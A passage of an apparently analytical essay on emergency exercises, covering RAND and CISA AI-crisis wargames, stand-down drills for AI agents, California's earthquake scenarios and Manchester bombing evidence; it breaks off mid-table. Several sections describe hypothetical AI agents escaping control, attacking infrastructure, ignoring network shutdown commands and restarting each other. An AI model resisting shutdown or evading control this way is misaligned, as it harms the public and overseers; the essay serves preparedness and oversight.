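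The players' proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. The players also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would presumably help more victims protect themselves, but it could also reveal to a hostile state which systems were weak. The crisis also looked like an opportunity to make lasting preparations, because it brought attention, money and political will.

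Most of the priorities that emerged correspond to a particular difficulty in the discussion:

| Difficulty during the exercise | What players wanted beforehand |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew when attacks became a national crisis | Agreed thresholds for escalation |
| Agencies didn't know how exposed infrastructure and government systems were | Systematic reviews of cyber defences |
| Only the developer could assess the model | Independent technical experts |
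| The developer chose what to tell the government | Agreed flows of information, with public funding and contracts as leverage |
| International negotiations were too slow | Agreements that countries can activate quickly |
| Broad warnings were of little use | Specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk |

These requests are reasonable, but thresholds are hard to agree on. To apply a rule such as "convene the cabinet if AI-enabled attacks close three hospitals in a week", somebody has to establish that the attackers used AI, which might take longer than a week. A threshold based on damage alone would avoid this problem, but the cabinet would occasionally convene over a criminal gang's attack that did not involve AI.

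### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency also has two turns, but nobody knows at first who is responsible for the attack. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, an expert briefed the group in each turn, and the players discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had prepared. At the end, the facilitator asked them to reconsider their first decisions.

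In a group of 14, each player has less than nine minutes to speak on average, even if the briefings take no time. Players can point out that the government needs a shutdown plan, but they don't have nearly enough time to write one.

The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. An uncontrolled AI agent would require even closer cooperation with China, to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The players wanted to be able to identify an attacker quickly because the United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

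They also looked for measures that would be worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications. A small calculation shows how these measures compete with attribution (identifying the attacker). Let the damage be 10 if the government responds to the right culprit, 100 if it responds to the wrong one, and 40 if it takes only the measures that suit any culprit. If the advisers' confidence in their main suspect is *p*, acting against that suspect leads to average damage of

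10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*

This is below 40 only if *p* is more than two thirds. If better all-purpose measures limited the damage to 20, the advisers would need to be 89% sure before it made sense to act against a particular suspect. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that spending on resilience can partly replace spending on attribution, which matters because attribution may be impossible in the first few days.

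Players in every run wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, because shutting down everything would itself cause enormous harm. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to disconnect them. They had nothing better to start from than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too general for an engineer deciding what to unplug. Some players suggested building physical switches into machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two runs, players discussed the security and civil rights problems such switches would create.

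The players agreed less in the second turn, when they learned that AI agents were responsible. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The agents never communicated, so the players also wanted experts who could work out what such a system was trying to do.

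The four groups had very different members:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and 33 of the 50 players were analysts. Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to collect ideas, and this variety is useful for that, but it is a poor selection for preparing the people who would handle a real attack. Players in all four runs wanted quicker attribution, selective shutdowns and a back channel to China for dealing with an uncontrolled agent. Since a group of officials and a group of mostly junior analysts both reached these conclusions, they probably don't depend much on who played. They may still depend on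 the scenario, which all four groups shared.

The number of groups that raised a point is a poor measure of its importance. Players in only one run noted that AI agents that had spread this far would probably have compromised telecommunications, so officials couldn't trust their usual ways of reaching companies and allies. Many of the other measures players wanted depend on that contact. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing a problem like this, one run will probably miss it, but at least one of four groups will notice it 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). This is a good argument for exercises that are cheap enough to repeat.

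### Societal Warfare and 26 other games

Robot Insurgency belongs to a series of RAND games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again took the roles of the President's security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign in the United States that exploits anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, whereas in Robot Insurgency AI systems are the attackers.

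Notetakers used a standard template, which makes the seven discussions easier to compare. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks quickly enough to decide on a response. They also thought diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough against such a fast-moving campaign.

Another finding is that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. This is plausible, but the types of players RAND lists don't include state or local officials, who would know best what they lack. A governor's emergency manager, for example, might already have a federal contact but no technician who understands data centres, which would call for a different remedy.

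RAND has also combined observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The report again collects the issues, capabilities and playbooks (prepared plans for particular situations) that players considered important. With five scenarios, readers can see which needs recur across different kinds of crisis, such as an energy supply crisis and a cyberattack.

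According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations, compared with 37 in the reports on Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare and these five scenarios. Some included people who would have a role in a real incident. In May 2026, RAND and the Californian retreat centre Sunnylands held a meeting that included a "cyber surprise" exercise, attended by senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties and leaders of several AI laboratories. Including company leaders helps because they can say which information they would actually share, and officials can respond before an emergency.

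### CISA's two exercises and the playbook they fed

CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, lasted four hours and took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the other companies that took part. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how companies and government would share information and work together. CISA didn't disclose the storyline at the time.

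One aim was to examine the companies' own response procedures. Involving company employees has an advantage over asking an analyst to play a cabinet secretary, because a Microsoft employee can report what Microsoft would do. But an employee may be reluctant to reveal a weakness in front of competitors and a government agency.

CISA intended from the start to use the exercise for a playbook on AI security incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It also offers the exercise scenarios for other organisations to use.

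Of the AI exercises described here, this is the clearest example of organisers turning a discussion into a document and then testing it. The second exercise is especially valuable because people who try to use a draft find problems that its writers missed. CISA had already decided to write a playbook, however, so the need for one was not a finding. The playbook is also limited to cooperation. A company can use it to find out whom to call about an AI agent that is attacking a water utility, but it doesn't give CISA the power to disconnect the agent.

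### Lawmakers and armed forces

In July 2026, some members of the US House of Representatives, who can change what powers agencies have, discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). AI made the attacks more powerful, but the adversary was familiar. Such an exercise can help lawmakers think about defending infrastructure against a state, but it gives them less reason to ask who could shut down an AI agent that no state controls.

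NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Estonia in November 2026 used AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak in training for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). People who work with agents in this way may learn to recognise when one behaves strangely. But the agents were used as tools, and the exercise was not designed to test how people respond when one stops obeying.

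An AI agent can also play the opponent. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent playing China began by disrupting the logistics companies the US military depends on, then switched to targeting undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

### What AI developers rehearse

Outsiders know little about exercises inside AI companies. The most detailed account is Curi's October 2026 report for Axios, which Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that teams there discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios, and that the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

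The planning Curi describes is mostly political. Executives expect a catastrophic event, probably a large cyberattack, to turn the public against AI, and they want to shape the laws Congress would then consider. They have thought about whether Democrats would try to stop AI development and how that would affect the economy. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they believe that, they should also be rehearsing how to contain one. OpenAI's statement is consistent with such rehearsals, but it doesn't specify who takes part, how often they are held, or what the company has changed as a result.

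The Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy included a commitment to hold incident readiness exercises. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the commitment alone doesn't show what happened in any exercises.

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of a failed shutdown could help an attacker. But they could publish basic facts without much risk, such as how many exercises they held, whether outsiders observed them, and how many of the resulting corrective actions they have completed.

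National Law Review reports that the voluntary practices for AI agents that US agencies published in October 2026 include drills. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems. An agent consists of an AI model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The drill has to test both, because telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use those tools.

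The proposal also requires organisations to test agents together. Even if each agent stops 99% of the time and failures are unrelated, all 100 agents in a group will stop only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Agents that communicate with each other might do worse, because one that keeps running could restart the others.

West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, similarly argue that government cybersecurity as a whole needs realistic, military-style exercises as well as plans and checklists, so that agencies can find weaknesses before an attack. For AI incidents, a sensible order would be a discussion to identify which actions matter most, then a drill to check that people can carry them out.

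### The gaps that recur

Players in several exercises didn't know when an incident becomes a crisis, depended on companies for information, took too long to identify the attacker, or lacked the power to do what they wanted. Which of these problems was most prominent depended on the scenario, so they are not established weaknesses.

The question of when harm amounts to a crisis dominated the FlowGPT sessions, where the harm consists of many separate crimes. It was not among the main issues in Robot Insurgency, where 26 people are dead before the discussion begins. Attribution was central in Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, but Shamir and colleagues don't report it among the main issues in the FlowGPT sessions, presumably because everybody in that scenario knows that criminals are misusing FlowGPT. Players in a biological scenario had different needs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from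 the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposed capabilities.

Gaps in government power appear in a wider range of scenarios. Players in Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could shut down machines run by private companies. Societal Warfare recommends clarifying who has authority to respond to foreign influence campaigns. In the FlowGPT sessions, the government loses its leverage once criminals can download an equivalent model. A law that settles who may order a shutdown would solve only some of these problems.

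Dependence on companies is probably the best supported of the four. FlowGPT's developer controls what the government knows about the model. In Robot Insurgency, players noted that the government would need information from the owners and operators of affected networks, and perhaps help from AI laboratories, where most of the experts work. After Societal Warfare, RAND recommended that the government have greater visibility into AI development. Information sharing was also a main purpose of CISA's exercises.

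The exercises are not fully independent, though. The European sessions used RAND's Day After method, and Gregory Smith, the lead author of Robot Insurgency, also co-wrote the reports on Societal Warfare and Viral Uplift and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Researchers who share a method and colleagues may well look for the same problems. CISA's exercises are more independent of RAND's, so their focus on information sharing adds more support than another RAND game would.

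### Did designers build in the gaps they found?

The players' conclusions partly reflect how the scenarios were written. In the FlowGPT scenario, the government has no trustworthy way to assess the model, and players concluded that governments need independent experts. In Robot Insurgency, the attacker's identity is unknown throughout the first turn, and players asked for faster attribution. These conclusions may be correct, but the exercises add little evidence for them, because almost any sensible group would have reached them after reading the scenario.

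RAND reports that players in Societal Warfare concluded that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, even if the messages aren't convincing. But the designers had written a scenario in which the campaign exploits existing grievances, and the players then explained why it worked. No members of the public read the messages. The players' discussion can only suggest this explanation, which researchers could test with a survey experiment.

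The method of recording also favours finding gaps. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers looked for capabilities and playbooks that players wanted, including any that the discussion only implied. A group that thought existing arrangements were adequate would have given them less to record. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is reasonable when developing an exercise, but it may have steered later groups towards issues that earlier groups found interesting.

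The second turn of Robot Insurgency, set a week after the first, is written in advance, so the AI agents have spread around the world whatever the players decided in the first turn. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, which Smith and colleagues attribute partly to how far the scenario lets the agents spread. The players' conclusion is therefore evidence about how people react to a desperate situation, but little evidence about whether a real incident would be desperate.

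Designers have good reason to include weaknesses they believe are real, since an exercise in which everything works would teach little. Players' responses are most informative when they add something the scenario doesn't supply, such as the conflict between mobilising against China and asking for its help, or the disagreement about civilians destroying machines. But a reader can't tell whether the designers expected these results too. Designers could easily settle this by writing down before the first run which gaps they expect players to find, and publishing that list with the results.

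Organizers could also vary the scenario by giving half of the groups playing FlowGPT an independent laboratory's test results from the start, and the other half only the developer's assessment. If both halves took equally long to act, the government's main problem would probably be its reluctance to confront a company it had funded, which more technical experts wouldn't solve.

### What players' opinions can establish

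Players can be wrong about what their government is able to do. Even if 12 players agree that no shutdown plan exists, one may exist in a classified document that none of them has read. Robot Insurgency's players were mostly analysts, who are more likely to make this mistake than the official responsible for the plan. When players report a gap, there is therefore good reason to ask that official about it, and the answer may be more useful than another exercise.

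Exercises can also make a threat seem more serious. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) noted in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that participants took attacks on information infrastructure far more seriously as they learned about and debated them. The exercise may have corrected their complacency, or spending hours on an imaginary attack may have made it feel more likely. To separate these explanations, researchers would need at least a comparison group that learned the same facts from a briefing instead of an exercise.

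None of the published accounts of AI exercises described here includes a comparison group. Anyone claiming that the players are now better prepared needs one, but an organiser who only wants to find out what questions an AI crisis would raise does not. Girven, who works on RAND's games, describes them in exploratory terms, as a source of structured feedback in an area of policy that is still largely speculative.

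Follow-up is also rare. CISA used its second exercise to test a draft, but the RAND reports mostly end with needs and recommendations. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers continue to wargame scenarios, expand the government's access to AI expertise and make infrastructure more resilient. Protecting a power grid takes years and a much larger budget than holding another exercise, so counting exercises would overstate progress on the recommendations as a whole.

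Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with players who have some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, or with better protected infrastructure. This could be informative if similar groups played with and without each capability and independent judges compared their decisions. For instance, fast attribution might hardly help players who still can't shut anything down. The government would then know which gap to close first.

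## What California's named disaster scenarios changed

California's disaster scenarios have a much longer record than AI exercises, most of which are too recent to show whether anyone acts on what the players find. Since 2008 the US Geological Survey has published four scenarios that each follow one event from its natural cause to its social and economic consequences. Cities, utilities, companies and state agencies have used them in their planning.

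- ShakeOut (2008) is the magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the San Andreas Fault in which the water fails as the fires start.
- ARkStorm (2011) is 23 days of winter rain that flood California's Central Valley. "AR" stands for atmospheric river, a band of moist air that feeds such storms, and "k" for 1,000, because a storm this bad might come once in 500 to 1,000 years.
- The Tsunami Scenario (2013) begins with an earthquake off Alaska. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had asked what a tsunami would do to them.
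- HayWired (2017 onwards) is a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault near Oakland. Its name refers to the telephone, internet and power networks that it disrupts.

### Mentions in the news, in research and in local plans

Smithhisler and Burkardt (2023), in *The Science Application for Risk Reduction (SAFRR) Scenario Retrospective 2006–21*, reviewed all four scenarios for the Survey. They interviewed 20 people who helped write the scenarios or used them, counted mentions in the news and in academic papers, and searched Californian city and county plans for limiting disaster damage. Their evaluation is descriptive and doesn't formally assess the scenarios' effects, and they warn readers not to infer causes from it.

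| | ShakeOut | ARkStorm | Tsunami Scenario | HayWired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media items | Over 67,000 | 105 | 8 | 98 |
| Academic papers that cite it | 300 | 113 | 58 | 59 |
| Papers that use its data or models | 128 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Papers on its use in planning or procedures | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Local hazard plans that cite it | 34 | 23 | 7 | 8 |

The media figures aren't comparable across the four scenarios, because a commercial tracking service counted coverage of ShakeOut and the researchers searched for coverage of the other three by hand. The service also mistakenly counted an article about Japan's economy that contained both "earthquake" and "shakeout", which at least 42 outlets had run.

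Judging by academic citations, the scenarios seem to have been more useful to scientists than to researchers who study emergency planning. In 198 citations across all four scenarios, researchers used a scenario's data or models in new work, and in only 15 did they discuss its use in planning or procedures. But a fire chief who changes her plans because of ShakeOut is unlikely to write a journal article about it, so the low count doesn't show that planners ignore the scenarios.

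Local hazard plans are better evidence, because a city or county needs a federally approved plan to qualify for some disaster grants, but the counts are still hard to interpret. Many of the 34 plans that cite ShakeOut refer to the annual earthquake drill of the same name rather than the scenario. Seven counties hired the same consulting company, which put the same ARkStorm chapter in each plan, so a county could cite ARkStorm even if nobody in its emergency office knew about the scenario.

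The counts also exclude some uses of the scenarios. Several coastal cities took their tsunami information from a regional association that had helped with the Tsunami Scenario, but didn't cite the scenario. More than two thirds of the plans were older than HayWired. The retrospective says in one passage that HayWired appears in eight plans and in another that it appears in nine. The state's hazard plan uses all four scenarios.

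Smithhisler and Burkardt also built a set of checklists for evaluating scenarios, with one point for each recommended practice a scenario followed. The checklists cover whether a scenario is actionable, longitudinal (likely to stay in use), educational, relevant and thorough. ShakeOut scored highest on "actionable" because of its public campaign and events, and each new scenario was more thorough than the last. All four had room to improve on accessibility and on staying in use. The totals count what the planners did, and don't measure how well they did it or what resulted. The researchers derived the checklists partly from interviews about these same four scenarios, so a good score doesn't independently confirm that a scenario works.

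The evidence most relevant to readiness comes from a few reports about real emergencies. A network of Californian water utilities used its work on ShakeOut and ARkStorm to create a "water desk", a position in an emergency centre that coordinates help and repairs for water systems. Responders activated it after an earthquake in northern Baja California in 2010, and Smithhisler and Burkardt quote an account that it "worked well". Several interviewees also said that the ShakeOut and HayWired chapters on fires after earthquakes had helped them in the wildfire seasons of 2017, 2018 and 2020, which would mean that preparing for one hazard helped with another. However, these reports come from people close to the scenarios, and nobody compared their response with that of similar agencies that hadn't used them. Emergency managers and responders, who could say most about this, are underrepresented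 among the 20 interviewees because they were busy with the pandemic and large wildfires.

### Sixty-three people who mostly like scenarios

Rodgers and colleagues come closer to examining what the scenarios changed. Their 63 interviews, supported by a literature review and official documents, covered California's earthquake scenarios in general and work done before an earthquake to reduce damage.

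When asked how likely they were to recommend scenarios to decision-makers, 80% of the interviewees gave a 9 or 10 and 6% gave a 6 or less, for a recommendation score of 74 on a scale from −100 to 100. Nearly three quarters gave a 10.

This is impressive, but the researchers chose interviewees partly for their involvement in the subject, then asked them to suggest others. Suppose 50 of 500 local governments use scenarios, and that 90% of the users and 20% of the rest would strongly recommend them. A study that interviewed only users would find 90% support, although support across all 500 is 27%. An official who glanced at ShakeOut in 2008 and never used it is hard to find through enthusiasts' recommendations. Some interviewees did say that their organisations didn't use scenarios, mostly because they didn't understand them or because scenarios didn't fit their routines.

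Interviewees considered six features effective, from collaborative development to clear communication. These are sensible recommendations, but they mostly reflect what people remember about scenarios they consider successful. To find out which features matter, researchers would also need to study scenarios that had the same features but led to no changes.

The Geological Survey has difficulty making specific recommendations, one of the six, because it isn't allowed to recommend policy. One developer complained to Smithhisler and Burkardt that the Survey hands over important work but has no one whose job is to make sure officials use it. Some users also asked for clearer recommendations because they didn't want to read hundreds of pages to work out their next step.

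### Programmes linked to scenarios

Rodgers and colleagues connect scenarios with some very large investments, but the strength of the connection varies:

| Programme | Scenario used | Other influences and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water system upgrades east of San Francisco Bay, over $350 million | The utility's internal study of four Hayward Fault earthquakes | The study found weaknesses that could interrupt service for nearly six months |
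| Bay Area Rapid Transit upgrades, $1.457 billion | A study of the rail system's weaknesses, completed in 2002 | The agency used it to win support, and voters approved a $980 million bond |
| San Francisco's apartment retrofit law, 2013 | Scenarios made for the city's own safety programme | The law cites the study, but a new mayor and years of public meetings also helped |
| Los Angeles retrofit laws, 2015 | ShakeOut | A new mayor, an economic recovery and a partnership with the Survey |
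| State highway bridge retrofits, several billion dollars | Published scenarios played a minor role | Earthquakes in 1971, 1987 and 1989 started or accelerated the work |

California had both published earthquake scenarios and a huge bridge programme, but researchers who examined the official reports found that real earthquakes were the main cause of the programme. This is a warning against assuming that scenarios led to a programme just because both existed.

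They conclude that it may often be impossible to show that a scenario directly caused a particular measure. They also find that developing a scenario with its users and distributing the results was very rarely enough. Somebody had to keep working on it, with money and political support.

### From ShakeOut to the Los Angeles retrofit laws

Los Angeles has many older wooden apartment buildings with parking or shops on the ground floor. The openings weaken that floor, so the floors above can collapse onto it in an earthquake. Engineers call these soft-story buildings. Older concrete buildings can also be dangerous if they break instead of bending.

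The 2008 ShakeOut report estimated the damage to both types, yet the city took no significant action on it for more than five years. The report already had many of the features that interviewees consider effective. Respected scientists had written it, the earthquake was plausible, and there was a version for the general public.

After a new mayor took office, the city formed a partnership with the Survey. Lucy Jones, the lead author of the ShakeOut report, worked on the resulting plan, *Resilience by Design*, which the city published in 2014. The plan used ShakeOut to set four priorities: soft-story buildings, brittle concrete buildings, the water system and telecommunications.

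The city passed its soft-story law in October 2015. A clause explaining why the law should take effect immediately cites a presentation by Jones on how earthquakes damage such housing. That year the city also required owners to retrofit brittle concrete buildings and set a higher earthquake standard for new telecommunications towers. By March 2022, owners had retrofitted over 7,500 soft-story buildings.

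Several nearby cities followed, including Pasadena, Beverly Hills and West Hollywood. Interviewees said these cities were responding both to Los Angeles's example and to a regional programme that helped them address ShakeOut's priorities.

This sequence of events is well documented, and its first steps would be hard to explain without ShakeOut, because the plan explicitly used its results. It is much less clear what would have happened without the scenario.

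Past earthquakes are the most obvious alternative explanation. The 1994 Northridge earthquake killed 16 people in one soft-story apartment building in Los Angeles, so the city knew these buildings were dangerous long before ShakeOut. Neighbouring Santa Monica passed a mandatory retrofit law after Northridge, also long before ShakeOut, but enforcement faded as staff left and Santa Monica had to pass a new law in 2017. However, Northridge can't easily explain why Los Angeles waited until 2015 to require retrofits.

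ShakeOut doesn't explain the delay either, because it had been available since 2008. The new mayor explains the timing better, and interviewees considered his support and the partnership with the Survey especially important. The end of the financial and property crisis probably mattered too, because it is easier to make landlords pay for repairs when they aren't close to bankruptcy. The city would still have needed some other way to decide which buildings to start with.

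Engineers and other specialists had also been campaigning for decades. An earlier Los Angeles law on brick buildings took more than ten years to pass, and supporters presented casualty estimates from a 1981 scenario to the city council near the end of that period. Berkeley began subsidising retrofits in 1990, and San Francisco passed its mandatory retrofit law two years before Los Angeles did. Los Angeles might therefore have followed other cities even without its own scenario.

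The case for ShakeOut is stronger for the water system. The three aqueducts that bring water to Southern California all cross the San Andreas Fault. Engineers already knew that an earthquake could damage them. ShakeOut showed that one earthquake could break all three at once, and that damage to roads, power and telephones would slow the repairs. No earthquake in Los Angeles in the past century had shown this. The agencies responsible for the aqueducts then set up a joint task force, and the city's water department began installing stronger pipes and appointed an official to oversee the system's resilience. A scenario can plausibly add more here than for apartment buildings, whose weakness people had already seen on television.

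How much credit ShakeOut deserves for the retrofit laws depends on what the city would have done without it. If the city would have passed them three years later anyway, the scenario made a difference only if an earthquake strikes during those three years. Earthquakes of ShakeOut's size happen on that part of the fault about once every 150 years on average, so the chance is roughly 2%, and smaller earthquakes would add to this. But if the city would never have acted, the benefit lasts as long as the buildings stand. We can't determine from the interviews which case is closer to the truth, and people who spent years on ShakeOut understandably tend to prefer the second.

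The retrofits are good evidence that a scenario can lead somebody to act on its findings. But even a generous estimate wouldn't show that Los Angeles became better at emergency response, because a stronger building protects its tenants even if officials are no quicker to detect a problem or make decisions.

### What the name contributed

ShakeOut is by far the best known of the four names. Three people told Smithhisler and Burkardt that its branding made the Great ShakeOut, an annual drill in which people practise how to "drop, cover, and hold on", an international success. About 40% of ShakeOut's classified media mentions are passing references, compared with about 20% for the other scenarios. The researchers take this as a sign that journalists expect readers to recognise the name. It may also mean that many of the articles tell readers little about the scenario.

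The name seems to bring the advice back when people need it. After a magnitude 5.7 earthquake near Salt Lake City in March 2020, the number of Utah media items mentioning ShakeOut rose to 105, from 4 the month before. Many news reports of recent earthquakes repeated the advice to drop, cover and hold on. ARkStorm also appeared more often in the news during the winter storms of 2017 and 2019, and some scientists now use "ARkStorm" as a general term for such storms.

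But the ShakeOut drill is very different from the scenario. In 2012, over 1.3 million people registered for New Zealand's first national ShakeOut, though they had no reason to worry about the San Andreas Fault. New Zealand adopted the drill's name and simple instruction without the scenario's details about California's aqueducts, fires and repair times.

Surveys suggest the drill itself is useful. In a follow-up survey of people who had registered in New Zealand, 64% said taking part had led them to look for more information about earthquakes. Participants also reported doing more to prepare at home and at work. A 2020 survey found that participants were more likely to know what to do in an earthquake. But people who sign up for a drill may well already be keener to prepare, and a study of two school districts in Washington State could not determine whether the drill would reduce injuries.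 None of these surveys compares the same drill under different names.

The Tsunami Scenario, by contrast, has little name recognition. Its planners held events for port managers and other officials instead of a large public launch, to avoid competing with an existing state campaign. It appeared in only eight media items. Yet almost half of the academic papers that cite it use its data or models, a larger share than for ShakeOut. An interviewee also credited its policy recommendations with helping to bring about state maps of tsunami zones, which counties will use when they issue building permits. The water utility east of San Francisco Bay did even better without a public scenario. Rodgers and colleagues found that many unpublished scenarios had substantial effects, which name recognition can't explain.

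Comparing the four published scenarios can't show whether their names made a difference, because they also differ in age, hazard, region and publicity. ShakeOut is the oldest, involves the most famous fault and has a drill every October. None of the studies described here isolates the effect of the name. They are consistent with a fairly modest role, in which a good name helps the public remember an instruction, but an engineer with a list of weak pipes and a budget probably doesn't need one.

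ShakeOut teaches people to drop, cover and hold on, which is useful in almost any earthquake. A name such as "Robot Insurgency" comes with no such instruction. For an organisation that runs AI agents, the closest equivalent may be a regular stand-down drill, which tests whether the agents stop when told. Holding such drills on a set day each year would imitate ShakeOut better than choosing a more frightening title.

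### What carries over to AI

Institutions will probably take at least as long to act on AI scenarios as California took to act on earthquake scenarios. California has had destructive earthquakes for more than a century, and it has experienced building departments and voters who approve money for repairs. Los Angeles still needed five years and a new mayor to act, so an AI exercise that ends with a list of recommendations is unlikely to change much by itself. Before the first session, its organisers should arrange for the findings to go to someone with legal authority, particularly if the organisers can't recommend policy themselves.

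Some Californian utilities refused to take part, and interviewees suspected they feared legal liability if they admitted to weaknesses and didn't fix them. AI companies have the same reason to stay quiet. In one case, a consultant's damage estimate was about 100 times higher than the infrastructure owner's. The owner felt the consultant had ignored its expertise to make the story more dramatic. A cloud company may know best how long it takes to shut down a customer's machines, but it also has an interest in the answer. Planners should therefore get a second estimate and ask both sides to explain any difference.

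Large scenarios need smaller versions. Some counties rejected the Survey's scenarios because they described overwhelming damage. Planners found ARkStorm too big to tackle statewide, so they made separate versions for Ventura County and the area around Lake Tahoe. An AI scenario in which agents have spread around the world could likewise be narrowed to one hospital that has to keep treating patients while its software supplier investigates.

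Benthien's *HayWired Scenario Exercise Toolkit Development and Trainings* describes a toolkit that divides the HayWired earthquake scenario into 30 themes and 45 ideas for discussion exercises. Twenty of the ideas come with ready-made questions, maps and data. A company can rehearse only how it would pay its staff, for example, without reading the full three-volume scenario. More than 200 people from businesses, charities, government agencies and community groups attended workshops on the toolkit, where they took roles in imaginary organisations. This is evidence that people use it, though Benthien doesn't report what they changed afterwards. Still, reusing one carefully researched scenario in many small exercises is attractive when research is expensive.

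The scientific basis of earthquake scenarios is harder to carry over to AI. Interviewees trusted those scenarios largely because scientists agreed on them, and the physics of how faults slip and the ground shakes is fairly settled. Experts disagree about how AI agents will behave next year, let alone how likely they are to escape control, so copying the Geological Survey's format won't give an AI scenario the same credibility. It would be more honest to tell players which parts of the scenario are established, such as who can disconnect a machine, and which are guesses.

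Rodgers and colleagues found that earthquake safety campaigners repeatedly combined damage from a past earthquake with a scenario of the next one. The past damage proved that a type of building was dangerous, and the scenario showed how many such buildings were nearby. AI has far fewer real incidents, and an agent's behaviour in one of them may depend on a model that its developer has since replaced. Planners can still combine the two on a smaller scale by starting from a documented incident and asking what would have happened at their own organisation.

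Los Angeles could take seven years to get from ShakeOut in 2008 to its retrofit laws in 2015 because its weak apartment blocks hardly changed in that time. HayWired's planners started in November 2013 and published their first volume in April 2017, a reasonable pace for a fault that has produced major earthquakes every 100 to 220 years. If a fifth of an AI scenario's still-valid findings went out of date each year, only about 21% would hold after seven years (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Findings about institutions probably last longer than findings about software. If a law gives nobody the power to order a shutdown, that gap will remain after the next model comes out, so it makes sense to put more research into a scenario's institutional findings than into the technical details of the attack.

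Even then, building retrofits are easier to require than AI safeguards, because a city can tell landlords exactly how to strengthen a building, while an AI developer could move abroad or a model could get around its safeguards.

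## Whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies

To find out whether rehearsing an emergency improves the response to a real one, researchers need to study people who rehearsed an emergency and then faced a similar one, preferably alongside colleagues who hadn't rehearsed. The Los Angeles retrofits can't provide this evidence. Such comparisons are rare, but a 2017 terrorist attack in Manchester made one possible.

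### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 March 2017, 108 health service staff, mainly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff worked in real time on 187 simulated casualties from a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would receive. On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked the crowd leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena. He killed 22 people, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

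Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in Britain. They received 86 replies, 79 from Manchester. Of the respondents, 36 had recently taken part in an exercise and 50 hadn't. The two groups were similar in role, age and experience.

| Average rating, or share answering yes | Exercised | Had not exercised | p-value |
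|---|---|---|---|
| How well their training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
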